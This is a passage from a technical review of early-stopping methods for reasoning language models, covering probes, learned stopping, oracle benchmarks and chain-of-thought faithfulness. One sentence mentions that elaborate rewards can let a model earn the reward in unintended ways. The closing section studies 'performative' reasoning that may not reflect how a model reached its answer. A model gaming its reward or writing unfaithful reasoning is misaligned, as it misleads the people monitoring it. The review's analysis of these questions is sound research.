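DEER shortened the responses by 42 percent on MATH-500 but took 35 percent longer. Computers normally work on many questions at once, and part of the delay arose because this version of DEER waited for every question in a group to reach a checkpoint before evaluating any of them. DTSR let each question proceed at its own pace. In Yang and colleagues' own test, which used simpler software without grouping, DEER reduced the waiting time by 43 to 47 percent. They also describe a way to generate the trial answer and the next part of the trace at the same time, which avoids the delay but still uses the extra computation.

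PUMA checks less often, so more of its reduction in tokens becomes a reduction in time. It made the DeepSeek 7B model 1.4 times as fast, cutting time by 29 percent and tokens by 36 percent. In the same test, DEER was slower than generating the full trace on both models that Min and colleagues timed, while Dynasor was faster on the 7B model but much slower on the 14B one. Path monitoring avoids trial answers, but it shortens traces by only a few percent, so it can save little time.

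## Can stopping be learned?

Learned stopping can save between a fifth and more than half of the tokens, usually with little change in accuracy. It is less reliable on hard questions and on tasks unlike those in the training data.

One approach trains a small detector on the reasoning model's internal activity and leaves the model itself unchanged. The other retrains the model to end its thinking sooner, with no checks while it runs. Both need training, unlike most of the rules in the previous section. Learn-to-Stop, an early detector, gave the best balance of accuracy and length among the methods tested in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*.

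### A detector for correct answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether a model's internal activity shows if an intermediate answer is correct. They split traces from six open-weight models at words such as "wait" and "double-check". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer from each stretch and compared it with the answer key. They merged stretches without an answer into a neighboring stretch that had one. In the counting example, stretches that end in 70, 60 and 70 would be labeled wrong, right and wrong.

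Their detector, called a probe, reads the model's final layer at the last token of a stretch. The layer's output there is a long list of numbers, h. In its simplest form, the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds a constant b and converts the sum to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

This simple form was enough for many combinations of model and test set. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on MATH, and its probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 3 percentage points on average. On AIME the AUROC was 0.80, but only 37 percent of the answers the probe classed as correct were correct.

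Zhang and colleagues then used the MATH probe to stop the Llama model at the first answer whose probability exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6 percent and the model used 19 percent fewer tokens. With 0.85, it used 24 percent fewer and scored 88.2 percent. Stopping after a fixed number of answers scored up to 5 points lower at a similar length. However, this was a simulation on finished traces in which Gemini had already located the answers, which a live system would have to do itself.

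### A detector for the final answer

Labeling answers as right or wrong requires an answer key. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a detector to recognize when the model first reaches the answer it will eventually give, even if that answer is wrong. In the counting example, the training label would mark the second step, where 70 first appears, so even a perfect detector would give the same wrong answer, only sooner.

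A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model finds the stopping point by reading the finished trace, extracting the final answer, picking out the passage that first derives it and checking the choice. If the check fails, it tries again. This succeeded on about 75 percent of the traces from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The failed traces tended to be longer, with a median of 5,691 tokens compared with 3,037 for the successful ones, so the training data contains too few hard cases. Nagle and colleagues inspected 30 traces by hand and found that the chosen point followed a real derivation in 29.

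They collected about 110,000 traces for each reasoning model, three per question, on mathematics, Python programming and science. The detector is a copy of the reasoning model's last layer with a yes-or-no output. It makes a prediction at every token and ends the thinking when most of the last ten predictions are above 0.7. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3:

| Test set | Accuracy, full trace (%) | Accuracy, TERMINATOR (%) | Tokens, full trace | Tokens, TERMINATOR |
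|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 5,037 | 2,425 |
| AIME 2025 | 74.4 | 69.4 | 14,499 | 10,970 |
| HumanEval | 94.9 | 95.7 | 3,792 | 2,716 |
| GPQA | 58.0 | 55.7 | 8,594 | 7,543 |

The detector halves the length of the reasoning on MATH-500 with almost no loss of accuracy, but on AIME it cuts the length by only 24 percent and accuracy falls by 5 points. This is partly because it sometimes stops too soon. In about a third of the AIME traces, the final answer first appeared in the last fifth of the text, and the detector typically stopped these traces before that point. Averaged over the four test sets, accuracy fell by about 2 points for three of the four models tested and by about 6 for the smaller of two Ministral models.

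Nagle and colleagues report a better trade-off than earlier methods, including DEER, but DEER did unusually badly in their tests. It lowered the average accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 18 points, far more than Xiang and colleagues measured for Qwen3 models. Nagle and colleagues also argue that the detector has to predict at every token, because a version that predicted only at paragraph breaks scored 16 points lower. But that version kept only 24 percent of the average trace, compared with 68 percent for the full method, so it was stopping far too early, and a higher threshold might have fixed much of the problem.

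The detector needs no forced answers, so most of the saving in tokens is also a saving in time. On a sample of MATH-500 questions, the average wait fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds, even though the detector slowed generation by 11 percent. Preparing the training data took about 1,400 hours of GPU time per reasoning model. Nagle and colleagues estimate that making each trace 30 percent shorter would save that much GPU time over about 200,000 long questions.

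### Rewarding earlier answers

Developers commonly train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at a question, and a program rewards the correct ones. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. A correct attempt gets the same reward whether it is long or short, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to stop early.

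Dai, Yang and Si (2025), in *S-GRPO*, take the group of attempts from a single trace instead. They cut it at eight random points, insert "Time is limited, stop thinking and start answering" with the closing marker, and let the model write an answer. The full trace's own answer completes the group. Wrong answers earn nothing, and the k-th correct answer, counting from the start of the trace, earns

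$$r = \frac{1}{2^{\,k-1}}$$

Training reinforces answers whose reward is above the group's average. Suppose four cuts in the counting example give 50, 70, 60 and 60, and the full trace gives 70. The rewards are 0, 0, 1, ½ and 0, which average 0.3, so training makes both answers of 60 more likely and the rest less likely.

The effect of this rule depends on how hard the question is. On an easy question where all nine answers are right, the average reward is 0.22 and only the first three answers earn more than that, so training discourages the full trace even though its answer is correct. On a hard question where only the answers from the last cut and the full trace are correct, both earn more than the average, so the model learns to keep thinking. But Dai and colleagues filter the training questions to ensure that some early answers are correct, which excludes questions that only the full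 trace gets right.

Dai and colleagues trained four models on mathematics problems and tested them on four mathematics sets and GPQA-Diamond. Responses became 35 to 61 percent shorter, and the reported gains in accuracy were 0.7 to 6.1 points. The largest reported gain, for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, is too high. The model's five original scores average 72.2 percent, not the 70.0 they give, so the gain to 76.1 is about 4 points. Ordinary GRPO raised the same model to 76.0 percent without shortening its responses. For this model, the better accuracy probably came from the extra training, and the new reward made the responses shorter.

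Accuracy depends on how much reward later correct answers receive. When training rewarded only the shortest correct response, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote 11 percent fewer tokens than with S-GRPO, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 77.3 to 69.6 percent. Under that rule, a correct answer from a later cut gets no more reward than a wrong one, so training discourages longer reasoning even when it leads to the right answer.

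### Editing out the rest of the trace

In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary GRPO can cause overthinking because it reinforces all of a successful trace, including any needless checks after the answer. In their GRPO run, successful traces repeated their answer more often than failed traces on the same question, and words associated with checking became more common as training went on.

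Their method gives the model a shorter version of its own trace to prefer:

1. A program reads the trace sentence by sentence until it can extract an answer that matches the key.
2. From there on, it adds "Final Answer" after each sentence and lets the model finish. The edit point is the first sentence after which the model gives the same correct answer and ends its thinking. This avoids cutting in the middle of a calculation.
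3. The program keeps the text up to the edit point, closes the thinking with the answer and has the model write a new solution. It accepts the edit only if the solution is still correct.
4. An accepted edit scores 1, a correct unedited trace 0 and a wrong trace −1. Training then proceeds as in GRPO, on four traces and four edited counterparts per question.

In the counting example, 60 first becomes verifiable in the third step. A version edited to stop there would score 1, and the original, which ends in 70, would score −1. Both versions share the first three steps, so penalizing all of the original would also penalize that useful part. Wei and colleagues therefore leave the shared text out of the penalty.

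They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and tested them on three years of AIME, GPQA-Diamond and a programming test. The table shows average accuracy, with the average number of thinking tokens in brackets.

| Model | Original | S-GRPO | Dynamic Rollout Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 71.8 (17,407) | 71.5 (18,059) | 72.3 (12,545) |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.6 (13,609) | 62.2 (14,777) | 63.9 (10,572) |
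| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 80.8 (14,572) | 78.9 (15,897) | 79.8 (10,979) |

Editing reduced thinking by 22 to 28 percent and changed accuracy by at most 1 point. On selected AIME questions, most of the reduction came after the correct answer had appeared, as intended.

The S-GRPO column contradicts Dai and colleagues, who reported that S-GRPO made the same 8-billion-parameter model's responses 41 percent shorter and 2.4 points more accurate. Wei and colleagues used different training questions and smaller batches. Some of their S-GRPO runs collapsed, and for those they tested the last version saved before the collapse. For their own method, they chose the first version whose thinking had become short enough on validation questions. The comparison therefore favors editing, but it shows that S-GRPO's results depend on the training setup. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop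 Thinking?* (2026) warns that methods of this kind rely on elaborate rewards, which can make training unstable or let the model earn the reward in unintended ways.

### Losing useful checks

All these methods risk removing a check that would have caught an error. Min and colleagues found that when a training-free confidence rule stopped on a wrong answer, the full trace would have ended with the right one 42 percent of the time.

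Retraining could do more lasting damage, because the model may stop producing useful reasoning at all. When Wei and colleagues removed the protection for the shared text, the model wrote less before reaching the answer, and its accuracy later declined. Accuracy also fell when they skipped the second step above, which tests whether the model is ready to answer. Kang and colleagues found that including checks in a model's training data helps, so training on traces without them calls for caution.

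Stopping early may also have drawbacks that accuracy doesn't measure. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* reports that some correct answers from stopped traces lack enough reasoning to support them, which matters to a user who wants to check the work.

### Moving to new tasks

A detector trained on one kind of question may not work on another. The table shows the AUROC of Zhang and colleagues' probes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

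| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but the one trained on GSM8K did little better than chance on logic questions. Transfer also depends on the model. With QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH scored only 0.55 on GSM8K.

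A probe can rank answers well on a new dataset and still need a new threshold there. The logic probe ranked AIME answers well, but its probabilities were off by 31 percentage points on average. The MATH probe's were off by 28, probably because its estimates were too high. In the MATH training data, 77 percent of the model's intermediate answers were right, compared with 35 percent for AIME. A threshold of 0.85 set on MATH could therefore stop many AIME traces on wrong answers.

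*StopLoss* (2026) trains a monitor to stop AI agents that are likely to fail at a task. On two benchmarks, the monitor distinguished failing runs from successful ones almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.622 and 0.614. Yet with the same threshold, it wrongly stopped 1.0 percent of successful runs on the first and 27.8 percent on the second. One likely reason is that longer runs get more checks, and a single high score ends the run. If each check had an independent 2 percent chance of a false alarm, 10 checks would wrongly stop 18 percent of successful runs and 50 checks would stop 64 percent.

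Other results are more encouraging. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trains a probe to abandon questions that the model is likely to get wrong. The probe worked well when moved from GSM8K to OlympiadBench and slightly less well in the other direction, though both are sets of mathematics problems. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) applies a probe trained on mathematics, unchanged, to agents that think before each action in two simulated environments. It reports that the probe worked in both, although they need very different amounts of thinking.

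When the task changes, TERMINATOR mostly cuts too little rather than too much. A version trained only on programming kept 96 percent of the average GPQA trace, so it saved almost nothing but did little harm. Each reasoning model also needs its own detector. Dynamic Rollout Editing, trained only on mathematics, shortened thinking by 23 to 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond but by only 8 to 17 percent on programming.

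### What is the detector picking up?

A probe can predict correctness just by recognizing easy questions, without any information about whether a particular answer is right. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a probe predicted whether the model would eventually be correct with an AUROC above 0.8 after just eight tokens of reasoning. Eight tokens are too few to solve most problems, so the probe may well have been detecting the difficulty of the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this possibility and finds that, early in the reasoning, internal activity adds little to predictions across questions once difficulty is taken into account. It still helps distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which is what a stopping rule has to do.

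The detector may instead be responding to an answer being stated. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines probes placed shortly before a model mentions a possible answer. At the positions it selected, probes recovered the answer about to be mentioned much more accurately than the final answer. The paper recommends training a probe for the next mention alongside any probe for the final answer, to see whether the final-answer probe adds anything. The same caution applies to studies such as *Reasoning Theater*, which use probes to test whether a model has settled on an answer before saying so.

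Zhang and colleagues' main probe is partly protected against this error because all its training examples contain a stated answer, right or wrong. Detecting that an answer has been stated therefore doesn't help it separate right answers from wrong ones. Zhang's team also trained a probe to predict correctness before the answer appeared. It was 65 percent accurate a tenth of the way through a stretch and 79 percent accurate at its best. But 77 percent of the answers in the training data were right, so a detector that called every answer right might have done about as well.

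TERMINATOR is more exposed, because its training target is the point where an answer appears. Nagle and colleagues found that the model's confidence in its next tokens peaks, on average, where the final answer first appears and drops right after. Any confidently stated answer might produce the same pattern, including one that the model later corrects. The clearest test would use traces where the model states one answer and then replaces it. Nagle and colleagues consider it impractical to find every candidate answer in a trace, but Zhang and colleagues have already done much of this for mathematics by labeling with Gemini.

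## How close do stopping rules come to the best possible?

Existing stopping rules fall well short of a perfect one, which would end every trace at its best point. According to the largest study, a perfect rule could match the accuracy of full traces with about a seventh of their thinking tokens. It would also get more answers right, but it is uncertain how many more. The estimates are too high because researchers use the correct answers to pick the best of many noisy measurements.

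### Finding the best point in a trace

Guan and colleagues, who also proposed path monitoring, built a benchmark called OTBench to compare stopping methods with a perfect one. It has 963 questions: 90 from three years of AIME, all of MATH-500, 198 from GPQA-Diamond and 175 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. Six open-weight models each wrote 16 traces per question. The researchers cut each trace about every 256 tokens and had the model give 16 forced answers at each cut. The accuracy P(k) is the share of answers at cut k that are correct, where k = 0 is the start of the trace and k = n is its end.

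The best cut, k*, is the earliest one with the highest measured accuracy. If L(k) is the number of thinking tokens up to cut k, the two measures of overthinking are

$$\text{OR} = 1 - \frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)}, \qquad \text{AD} = P(k^*) - P(n)$$

The overthinking ratio (OR) is the share of thinking tokens that come after the best cut, and the accuracy degradation (AD) is the accuracy lost by continuing from there to the end. Suppose a trace has 4,000 tokens and the best cut is after 1,000, where 14 of 16 forced answers are correct. At the end, 13 of 16 are correct. The OR is then 75 percent and the AD is 6.25 percentage points.

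On average, 64.3 percent of thinking tokens came after the best cut, and full thinking scored 9.03 points below it. The model with the highest ratio, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking (74.4 percent), had the smallest loss (5.64 points). The test sets also differed widely:

| Test set | Accuracy of full traces (%) | Thinking tokens | Tokens after the best cut (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.6 | 3,678 | 78.8 | 1.83 |
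| AIME | 67.2 | 13,121 | 57.2 | 4.88 |
| LiveCodeBench | 62.1 | 10,659 | 59.9 | 12.42 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 63.2 | 5,668 | 61.4 | 16.98 |

Redundancy and loss have different causes, so high redundancy doesn't imply high loss. On an easy question, all 16 forced answers may be correct early and stay correct, which makes most of the trace redundant but doesn't reduce accuracy. Full traces on MATH-500 are already right about 95 percent of the time, so the best cuts can't beat them by more than about 5 points. GPQA leaves far more room for improvement, and a model that switches between the four options will often favor the right one at some cut.

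A high ratio can also mean that the model never found the answer. If every forced answer is wrong, all the cuts tie at zero, and the earliest one, before any thinking, counts as the best. The whole trace then counts as redundant, and the loss is zero. Stopping immediately would not have lowered the score, but the model did not keep thinking past a correct answer.

Even when the same model produced two traces for the same question, their ratios differed by an average of 20.23 points and their losses by 10.06. Some of this difference is measurement noise, since an accuracy estimated from 16 answers has a standard error of up to 12.5 points.

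### Three ways to limit thinking

Guan and colleagues then calculated the best possible results for three strategies. Dynamic routing decides for each question whether the model thinks in full or not at all. A fixed budget sets a token limit for each question, which applies to all 16 traces. Dynamic early exit chooses a stopping point for each trace separately. For each strategy, an oracle that knows all the measured accuracies solves

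$$F(B) = \max \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} r_u(a_u) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} c_u(a_u) \le B$$

Here u is a question or a trace, a_u is the choice made for it, r_u is the resulting accuracy and c_u is the number of thinking tokens. The curve F(B), called a Pareto frontier, gives the highest accuracy possible for an average budget of B tokens. The table shows averages over all models and test sets, with budgets as percentages of full thinking.

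| Strategy | Highest accuracy (%) | Budget to reach it (%) | Budget to match full thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think or don't think | 73 | 94.2 | 71.4 |
| One limit per question | 76 | 87.2 | 35.0 |
| One stop per trace | 81 | 58.6 | 14.2 |

Full thinking scores 72.3 percent by the same measurements. A more flexible strategy can't have a lower ceiling than a less flexible one, because it can reproduce any of the same choices. A limit of zero or a very high limit reproduces the choice between thinking and not thinking, and separate stops can reproduce any shared limit. The order of the three ceilings therefore follows from logic, and the experiment shows only the size of the gaps. Separate stops help when, for example, one trace is at its best after 1,000 tokens and another trace of the same question after 5,000, because any shared limit misses the best stopping point of at least one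 of them.

The budgets leave out the tokens in the forced answers, which is a serious omission. The traces contain 577 million tokens, but Guan and colleagues report 70.5 billion for the whole procedure, so forced answers must account for nearly all the rest. There are about 37.5 million forced answers, so they average almost 1,900 tokens each. A budget of 14.2 percent allows about 1,200 thinking tokens per trace, so the model may do more work in the uncounted answer than in the thinking the budget covers.

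### How much of the ceiling is luck?

The ceiling of 81 percent is the accuracy of full thinking plus the average loss of 9.03 points, so any error in that loss carries over to the ceiling. Taking the highest of many noisy measurements inflates the loss. Suppose a trace has 20 cuts and a forced answer is right half the time at each, so thinking makes no difference. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut would show 11.7 correct answers on average, or 73 percent. The measured loss would be 23 points even though the true loss is zero. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong don't produce this error, so the average error is smaller.

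Guan and colleagues checked how the results change with fewer forced answers per cut:

| Answers per cut | Tokens after the best cut (%) | Loss (points) | Same best cut as with 16 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.7 | 11.07 | 52 |
| 8 | 69.1 | 9.87 | 70 |
| 12 | 66.2 | 9.34 | 85 |
| 16 | 64.3 | 9.03 | 100 |

Both measures were still falling at 16 answers per cut, so more answers would presumably lower them further. The formula 7.0 + 8.2/√m, where m is the number of answers per cut, reproduces all four losses to within 0.03 points. If the pattern continued, the loss would approach 7 points and the ceiling 79 percent, though this is only a rough extrapolation. The published uncertainty range for the loss, 8.36 to 9.72 points, doesn't include the error from the limited number of answers because it treats the measured accuracies as exact. The number of traces matters much less. With only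 two traces per question, the average loss would still be between 8.7 and 9.4 points.

More forced answers would remove the noise, but the oracle would still have the advantage of hindsight, because it could stop at a lucky guess that the model soon drops. The ceiling for one limit per question is more reliable, because each accuracy used to calculate it is an average over 256 answers from 16 traces. That ceiling is less than 4 points above the accuracy of full thinking.

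The spacing of the cuts could matter too. Guan and colleagues also divided the traces into steps of about 128 and 512 tokens, but didn't force answers at the new cuts. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, the number of traces with a correct early answer but a wrong final one rose from five to seven, out of 240, when the traces were checked every 256 tokens instead of every 512.

The two studies largely agree on MATH-500, the only benchmark *Conserved Verdicts* used to measure its gains. Oracle stopping gained 1.8 points for one of its models and 2.5 for the other, and Guan and colleagues found an average loss of similar size, 1.83 points, on the same benchmark. Most of their 9-point overall loss comes from GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. The *Conserved Verdicts* estimates are imprecise, since each gain amounts to two traces, out of 110 for the first model and 80 for the second.

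The possible savings depend just as much on what counts as having an answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) looks for the first point where a program could read the correct answer from the text, without forcing the model to answer. Stopping correct responses at that point and leaving wrong ones unchanged would improve median efficiency by 30 percent on CogniLoad, one of the paper's four reasoning tests, but by less than half a percent on the other three.

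### How far do existing methods get?

Guan and colleagues tested one public method for each strategy on held-out questions. ThinkSwitcher predicts from the question how much thinking would help, and Predictive Scheduling predicts how many tokens the question needs. ThinkBrake stops a trace when the closing marker is almost as probable as the most likely other token. All three fell below the frontier for their strategy. Guan and colleagues show the gaps only in a graph and don't report what share of the possible gain each method achieved. They also adapted the methods to their own cuts, so the original versions may perform differently. *ThinkBrake* had estimated that perfect stopping would use 54 percent fewer thinking tokens on mathematics and reduce the error rate to 6 percent.

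*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* gives figures for ten methods, none of them designed by its own research team. It replays the same stored traces to each method, so all of them face the same reasoning. Its oracle tries a set of preset token limits and picks the smallest one that gives a correct answer. These are the average accuracies, in percent, on three mathematics sets, GPQA-Diamond and part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects:

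| Model | No thinking | Full trace | DEER | PUMA | TERMINATOR | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.7 | 59.0 | 57.3 | 56.4 | 30.2 | 70.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 38.1 | 82.4 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 45.0 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.9 | 80.2 | 68.6 | 65.1 | 57.2 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3 | 82.1 | 74.0 | 78.4 | 63.3 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 29.7 | 74.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 28.6 | 85.8 |

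DEER and PUMA lost 2 to 15 points of accuracy on every model, although their designers had reported gains. To account for token use, the audit multiplies the share of the oracle's accuracy gain that a method achieves by the ratio of the oracle's tokens to the method's. A method that matches the oracle on both scores 1. With gpt-oss-20b, DEER scored 0.38, while a method that hardly changed the traces scored 0.19. The highest score on each model was between 0.21 and 0.41.

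Results were worse on other tasks. On programming, the best score was below 0.15 for four of the five models. On two tests of factual accuracy, Qwen3.5-4B got 46.5 percent right with DEER and 52.4 percent without any thinking. The oracle scored 68.3 percent, but one of these tests has yes-or-no questions, where lucky guesses are especially likely.

The audit's results for TERMINATOR are weak evidence about the original version. The audit retrained it only on mathematics problems and labeled the stopping points differently. Nagle and colleagues also trained it on programming and science, and their version lost only about 2 points on most models. The audit also used a version of DTSR that prompts for the score inside the running trace, which Xiang and colleagues had already found to be worse.

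For most methods, the most common failure was stopping before the model had a reliable answer. *Conserved Verdicts* suggests this happens because many detectors estimate only one of the two probabilities they need. A rule should stop only if the current answer is more likely to be right than the final one would be. Suppose two traces each have a 50 percent chance of ending with the right answer, but the current answer has a 75 percent chance of being right in the first and a 25 percent chance in the second. The rule should stop only the first trace, but a detector that predicts only the final result can't distinguish them.

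The same study replayed 44 versions of stopping rules on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. None improved accuracy while saving tokens. Those that saved tokens lost between 0.9 and 45.5 points of accuracy, while the oracle saved 39 percent of the tokens with no loss. The 110 traces are too few to rank the rules reliably, and this study too had adapted the rules to the places where it cut the traces.

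A learned stopping rule doesn't always save more tokens than a single token limit for all questions. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, compared the two on four models and five test sets. For both, they capped the share of all questions that full reasoning gets right but early stopping gets wrong. With a cap of 5 percent, the learned rule saved 10 to 17 percentage points more tokens than the fixed limit on mathematics with Qwen3, but on average it saved less on MMLU-Pro. In 8 of 15 settings, the method that saved more tokens changed with the cap. The researchers therefore recommend testing both on a sample of the questions a service receives.

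### Deciding before any thinking

In OTBench, choosing between full thinking and none has the lowest ceiling, less than 1 point above always thinking, and the choice is also hard to make well. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, used six early-exit methods to make this choice before the model had reasoned at all, with only the question and an empty or stock thinking section as input. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with average tokens in brackets.

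| Method | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 92.3 (1,687) | 93.0 (4,100) | 47.5 (8,447) |
| Never think | 87.6 (268) | 78.0 (781) | 19.2 (688) |
| Stated confidence | 89.5 (691) | 82.6 (1,776) | 29.3 (4,093) |
| Dynasor | 92.1 (1,330) | 89.2 (2,993) | 31.3 (4,778) |
| DEER | 92.6 (1,476) | 93.2 (3,912) | 47.0 (8,269) |
| Trained probe | 91.6 (1,394) | 92.2 (3,950) | 47.0 (8,190) |

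DEER kept its accuracy mainly by letting the model think on most questions. It skipped thinking on 18 percent of GSM8K questions and only 4 percent of GPQA questions, so it saved few tokens. Asking the model to state its confidence saved more than half the tokens on MATH-500, but skipping thinking on a random 70 percent of the questions would have used as many tokens and scored 82.5 percent. On GPQA, both stated confidence and Dynasor did worse than skipping thinking at random with the same number of tokens.

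Even these results are optimistic for DEER and the trained probe, because Tan and colleagues chose the thresholds for both by hand after seeing which worked best. No method was best in every case. The largest gains, 6.7 points on AIME 2025, probably each come from a single question. All the AIME percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that the test had 15 questions, not the 30 that Tan and colleagues state.

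When the 32-billion-parameter model skipped the thinking section, its accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at 94 percent, but its responses became slightly longer because it reasoned in the answer instead. On AIME, its responses grew by 25 percent. Tan and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens per response. In OTBench, which limited answers to 4,096 tokens, the same model scored only 80 percent on MATH-500 without thinking.

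## Is the reasoning that follows the answer only for show?

Some of the reasoning that follows the answer is only for show, mostly on easy questions that the model could answer without reasoning. But an early answer that never changes doesn't prove that the rest of the trace was useless, because later steps can catch errors. Researchers who alter or resample individual steps find that many have almost no effect on the answer, while others change it.

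People who read traces to learn why a model gave an answer, or whether it is behaving safely, need those traces to be faithful, meaning that they reflect the process that produced the answer. Early answering is a simple test of this. If a researcher cuts the trace halfway and the model gives the same answer, the second half may have played no part in producing it.

### The first truncation tests

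Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), before today's reasoning models existed. They asked a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters to think step by step, and its reasoning averaged four sentences. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tests, cut each sample short after each sentence in turn, and asked for the answer at each cut.

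They then plotted how often the answer matched the one given after the full reasoning, and measured the area over this curve (AOC). If the match rate averages 70 percent along the curve, the AOC is 0.3. A high AOC means the answer depended on the reasoning. In a second test, they put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, let the model continue from there and calculated the AOC again.

| Test | AOC, cutting | AOC, adding a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
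|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

On ARC Easy, the model was right 96 percent of the time without reasoning, so cutting the reasoning could change few answers. On LogiQA, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point, so reasoning can influence an answer without improving it.

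Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter one did, probably because the larger model could answer more questions directly. On addition problems, models of every size relied less on reasoning when the sums were easier.

Lanham and colleagues warn that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still accurately describe how the model reached that answer. They also had no independent record of the model's process to compare with the text.

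### Three readings of the same trace

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues apply early answering to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. Their questions come from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mainly tests recall, and from the much harder GPQA-Diamond. They compare the two methods described earlier, forced answers and a monitor that reads the text (Gemini 2.5 Flash), with a probe. The probe predicts the model's final choice from its internal activity over the whole trace so far.

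On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer usually matched the final choice from the start, long before the monitor could identify it. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how fast the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose along the trace and took the difference between the two slopes. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap between the benchmarks was much smaller for gpt-oss-120b, which scored 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

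This measure depends heavily on where the curves start. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85 to 100 percent over a trace and the monitor's from 10 to 100 percent. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.90, so the difference is 0.75. A probe that starts high has little room to rise, and the monitor has to start low because its instructions forbid guessing while the model is only reviewing the options. A large difference therefore shows mainly that the model could answer from the question alone, not that the later steps did nothing.

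Model size had an effect similar to the one Lanham and colleagues found. The probe could read the final answer earlier in the full DeepSeek-R1 than in the small models trained on its output, although the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions differed little from one another.

### Does backtracking reflect real doubt?

If a model often wrote "wait" while its internal activity showed no doubt, that would be strong evidence that its reasoning was for show. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the steps where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden insight. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90 percent throughout. These traces had 0.020 marked steps per reasoning step, compared with 0.045 in the other traces.

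According to the abstract, such changes of direction occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's reading. But steadily confident traces still had them 44 percent as often as the rest. Question difficulty could also explain the difference, because easy questions probably produce both more confidence and fewer changes of direction.

The timing of individual changes was inconsistent. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's reading as at other times. This pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and with gpt-oss-120b the written change tended to come before the jump. The results also varied with the window size and the definition of a jump. So the number of changes in a trace is some indication of how unsure the model was, but a single "wait" is weak evidence of what is happening inside the model at that moment.

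Two of their examples show how different traces can be. Asked about the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the meaning and went through the four options three times, although the probe's confidence was above 90 percent from the first step. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90 percent confidence in an answer that followed the rules of Python 2. At step 38, the model distinguished between the two versions and corrected its answer. Stopping at 90 percent confidence would have returned the wrong answer.

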